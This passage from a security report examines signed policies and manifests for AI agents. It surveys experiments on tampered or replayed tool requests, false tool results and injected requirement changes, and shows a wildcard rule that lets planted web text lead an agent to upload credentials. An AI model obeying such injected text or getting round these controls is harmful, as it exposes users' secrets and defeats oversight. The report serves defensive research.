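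Ana cannot tell from timestamps that an attacker has deleted the newest entries, because the remaining ones still have valid HMACs and timestamps. To detect the deletion, she needs a copy of the latest tᵢ on her laptop, or a count of the entries. Omega numbers the entries in its agents' stored memory with a trusted counter for a similar purpose. signet also suggests write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record for a set period. If the verifier sends each entry there immediately, an attacker who arrives later cannot remove it during that period.

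An external record also does not guarantee that its entries are true. For example, signet does not check the owner's name it receives from the calling program before recording it. A replaced verifier could load the attacker's policy, log the digest of Ana's policy instead, and get a genuine timestamp for that false entry. Timestamps therefore protect entries made before the break-in much better than those made after it.

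Attestation can make later entries more credible because it also identifies the software that produced them. When an Omega agent finishes a task, the user receives a report that covers the agent's code, the model, the user's policy, the input, the result and a random value from the user's request. Ana could compare the policy's digest in that report with the one she signed on her laptop. An attacker who replaced the policy engine before startup would also have to produce a report with the expected measurements, which should not be possible without breaking the hardware's protection or finding a bug in the measured software.

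## What tests of signed manifests show, and what a valid seal does not prove

Most of the evidence so far comes from documentation, source code and reported flaws. In 2026, two groups of researchers also ran experiments with signed manifests. One signed individual tool requests, and the other signed lists of a user's requirements. These manifests differ from both kinds described earlier, and neither group sealed a policy file on disk.

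### Signed tool requests

MCP gives agents a standard way to call tools, but it does not require anyone to sign a request or check its age before the tool runs. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, built a system that adds both checks. Its manifest is a record of one tool request, with the fields the user can see, the tool and permissions requested, and a timestamp. Each request goes through five steps:

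1. Software converts the model's request into a manifest in canonical form.
2. Policy rules check the format, the tool, the requested permissions and the timestamp. One failed rule is enough to reject the manifest.
3. A hardware security module signs the manifest's digest, so the model never has access to the private key.
4. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs.
5. An append-only log records the accepted manifest. Auditors receive a digest that depends on every entry, so they can detect a later change.

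The researchers processed batches of 100 to 50,000 artificial manifests with three language models (GPT 5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and mixed in invalid ones. The invalid manifests had expired, copied earlier requests, asked for permissions the policy did not allow, or had bad signatures or altered fields. In four scenarios modelled on healthcare, finance, document search and teams of agents, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the invalid manifests. Verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average.

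They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replayed manifests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| No signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| No freshness check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% |

Without the freshness check, most replayed requests got through despite their signatures, which is the rollback problem again.

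In the document-search scenario, the attack changed the tool's name and other details, and the signature check was responsible for rejecting the altered manifests. The system rejected 99.4% of them, although a correct check would reject every manifest changed since signing. Jamshidi and colleagues do not explain the other 0.6%, which could come from a software bug or a counting error.

Other security figures in the paper come from formulas. The upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is:

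P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

Here λ and κ measure the strength of the signature and the hash function, T is how long a manifest stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in the system's timing. With modern algorithms the first and last terms are negligible. The middle term looks wrong, because it shrinks as T grows, even though a longer validity period gives an attacker more time to reuse a manifest. The paper also gives a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰ that an incident escapes ten audits. That figure depends on each audit having a 90% chance of finding the incident, which the researchers label as an assumption.

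Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at every batch size, partly because news of revoked keys reached the verifier late. The paper defines a rate for valid manifests wrongly rejected but does not report it. In the largest batch, one signing key handled more than 80% of the work, so revoking it would have stopped most requests.

The description of the set-up is also unfinished. The table has the placeholder "specify actual scheme" where the signature algorithm should be, and the model settings and number of runs are missing. Part of the signing hardware may have been simulated. Nobody could repeat the experiment exactly, so its detection rates deserve little weight. The finding that signing and checking take milliseconds is more believable because it fits what is known about these algorithms. The researchers also assume that the key stays secret and the verifier is honest, which rules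 out attackers at levels 3 and 4.

### Signed requirements passed between agents

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment. They fixed their main hypotheses and scoring rules before the first run, disclosed later changes, and published their code and data.

In this set-up, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and writes instructions for two workers. Each worker proposes some of the settings, and a fourth agent, the merger, makes the final decision. A requirement can disappear or change along the way, so the orchestrator lists each one as an exact quotation from the request, together with a rule that a program can check. Ordinary code then discards any item whose quotation is not in the request, signs the list, verifies it on arrival and tests the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks a rule, the merger gets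 one more try. If that also fails, the system refuses to act.

The 48 artificial tasks concerned IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each had three settings and two mandatory requirements. The main model was Qwen3-8B, with 1,440 runs. Two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, did 36 of the tasks under fewer conditions, and OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna did 12.

The researchers tested normal operation and four other conditions: a relay shortened the messages, an attacker rewrote a requirement in transit, a worker received a tool result with the false claim that the user had changed a requirement, and the merger received one with the false claim that a requirement was optional. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results for normal operation and for tampering in transit. A decision counts as unsafe if it broke a requirement and the system carried it out. In the remaining runs,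 the system made no decision.

| How the requirements travelled | Normal: correct | Normal: unsafe | Tampering: correct | Tampering: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Structured JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 52.1% |
| Unsigned manifest, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 4.2% | 79.2% |
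| Signed manifest, checked by code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Signed manifest with the correct requirements | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With signed manifests, the system refused to act in 47 of 48 tampered runs (97.9%). The other run failed for a different reason, so none produced a decision. The researchers treat this as a sanity check, because any change to signed bytes breaks the signature. The result for unsigned manifests is more informative. The checking code worked, but it enforced the attacker's version of the requirement, and 79.2% of those tampered runs ended in an unsafe decision.

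Signing did not correct the orchestrator's own mistakes. In normal operation, its lists contained 85.1% of the real requirements, and only 70.4% of the listed items were right. Most errors were preferences it had listed as mandatory. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the unsafe decisions disappeared in all five conditions.

An attacker can exploit this weakness by changing the request before the orchestrator reads it. The researchers added one line to the request that withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. With signed manifests, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of those unsafe decisions, the list was already wrong when the code signed it.

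Chen and colleagues then tried a set of checks before signing, such as whether the list covered every sentence that expressed an obligation. These checks blocked all the unsafe decisions caused by the added line, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of normal requests for the three models. The researchers call this a best case because they took some of the checks' key phrases from the attack texts. An attacker who used other words might get through.

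### What carries over to a policy file

The percentages from that experiment do not apply to Ana's policy, because a model wrote a new list for every task, while Ana writes her policy herself and keeps it for months. The attackers also never had the signing key or access to the verifier, and none of them tried to bring back an old manifest.

The experiment also could not show how HMACs and signatures differ in practice, because no attacker could read the key. The original runs used an HMAC. When the researchers later replayed 832 stored manifests with Ed25519 signatures, every verdict stayed the same.

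Two findings do apply to files. First, even a program that enforces its policy well will enforce whatever text an unsealed policy contains. Second, a seal protects a policy only after it is signed. If Ana asks a language model to draft her policy from a project's documentation, an attacker can influence the draft by planting text in that documentation, and her signature will then protect the attacker's rule.

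### A careless rule with a valid signature

A valid seal proves that the policy is the text someone approved. That text may still be unsafe or incomplete, and the agent's software may enforce it badly.

Suppose Ana's agent needs to read a manual on docs.example.com. She could add that host, but she expects to need others, so she writes a wildcard:

```json
{
  "version": 8,
  "network_allow": ["*.example.com"],
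  "write_deny": ["/home/ana/.credentials"]
}
```

A colleague reviews the change, sees one edited line with a familiar name in it and approves it within a minute. Ana signs version 8 on her laptop.

The wildcard also covers uploads.example.com, where any customer can post and read files. A week later, text planted on a web page leads the model to upload the contents of Ana's credentials folder to that site. The policy forbids the agent to write to the folder but has never forbidden it to read the folder, which mattered less when the agent could contact only one host.

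Every check succeeds because the signature is valid, the version number is higher than the last one, nobody has changed the file since the verifier read it, and the verifier is intact. The attacker needed none of the four levels of access.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest that suggests how much a policy's content matters. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, while a separate program checked each transfer against the agent's signed permissions. When the permissions set high limits and allowed any recipient, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 when the permissions allowed no transfers. Both versions of the agent used the same model and checking software, so the permissions are the most likely reason for the difference. However, participants chose which version to attack, and Uchibeke founded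 the company that makes the software. The strict policy also left the agent unable to do its job, so the contest does not show that a useful policy would have been as safe.

A rule can also fail to express what its owner intended. In a test case from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the intended policy lets an agent send public results to one service but never a secret it has read. The software checks only where the data goes, so the agent can send the secret to the permitted service. Ana's earlier policy has the same gap because it doesn't limit what the agent sends to api.example.com.

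High enforcement scores do not show that a policy allows only what it should. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that a system based on signed operations caught every violation in 174 test cases, with no false alarms. A violation there means an operation that lacks a valid signature or breaks the policy. Version 8 allows the upload to uploads.example.com, so a perfect enforcer would let it through.

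*CONTINUITY* (2026), which concerns chains of controls around an agent, separates three questions: whether a signature is valid, whether the signer has the right role, and whether the step from input to output is allowed. For a policy, the third check could compare the new version with the last signed one. That comparison would have flagged the wildcard, though Ana could still have approved it.

The seal still helped Ana. With it, the agent loads the text that she and her colleague read, so ten more minutes of review would have had a lasting effect. If the file had been unsealed, even a perfect review of version 8 would have protected her only until some program next wrote to it. After the theft, they can also find the approved line that allowed it without wondering whether someone changed the file.

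This reply is sound as long as someone reviews the policy before signing it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and 58% had never changed since being added. These figures don't measure review directly, and many of the files contain coding conventions and no permissions. Still, a team that copies a policy and signs it without reading it has sealed rules that someone outside the team chose.

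### Has anyone attacked a policy seal?

Most tests of seals are unit tests, including those in LocalGPT's source code. A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can confirm that a changed file fails the check, but only for changes the developers thought of. In an adversarial evaluation, someone tries to defeat the whole system by any route their access allows. Unit tests can miss a flaw like NemoClaw's blank digest field, which an attacker would soon find.

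As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an adversarial test of a sealed agent policy on disk against attackers at levels 2, 3 or 4, though several studies come close.

For level 1, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) reports 55 attacks on an agent's own memory, instructions and configuration, assuming an attacker had already taken control of the agent. AIDE, a program that detects file changes by comparing digests, flagged 52 of them. It also raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal runs, because agents often update these files legitimately. A policy that only Ana edits should cause far fewer false alarms. The agent could not write to the monitoring software or its records, so the study does not cover attacks on the seal itself.

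The same study tested ways of locking one of the agent's memory files. When an administrator owned the file and made it read-only, the agent could still delete or replace it because it could write to the folder. Landlock, AppArmor and Linux's "immutable" flag each blocked all six kinds of change tested. They also blocked updates that the owner had approved, which is a serious drawback for a memory file but a small one for a policy.

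*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) covers part of levels 2 and 3, but for machine learning models. The tool stores a digest and an optional HMAC in a file beside the model. It behaved as Dhekne had predicted in eight planned scenarios. For example, it accepted a forgery made with the shared key and a replayed file with its old, valid seal. These results agree with the table of access levels near the start of this report, but the scenarios checked limits that Dhekne already knew about.

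*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) includes forged signatures and requests for an outdated policy among its attacks on a system that approves agents' actions. It assumes that the attacker has not compromised the system's trusted configuration, so it does not reach level 4.

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges the same gap. It describes a system that checks agents' code before publication. The checks worked as designed in drills, but no agent tried to reach the verifier, although the checks and the publishing step ran under the same user account.

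The best precedent is still the work on Chromium, in which researchers defeated the HMACs on browser settings. A similar test for agents would give a skilled tester, or a capable model, a stated level of access and the goal of making the agent run under a policy that its owner never approved. The test should measure how often the tester succeeds and how often the owner receives a warning. It should also measure how much ordinary work the agent still finishes, because otherwise a verifier that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
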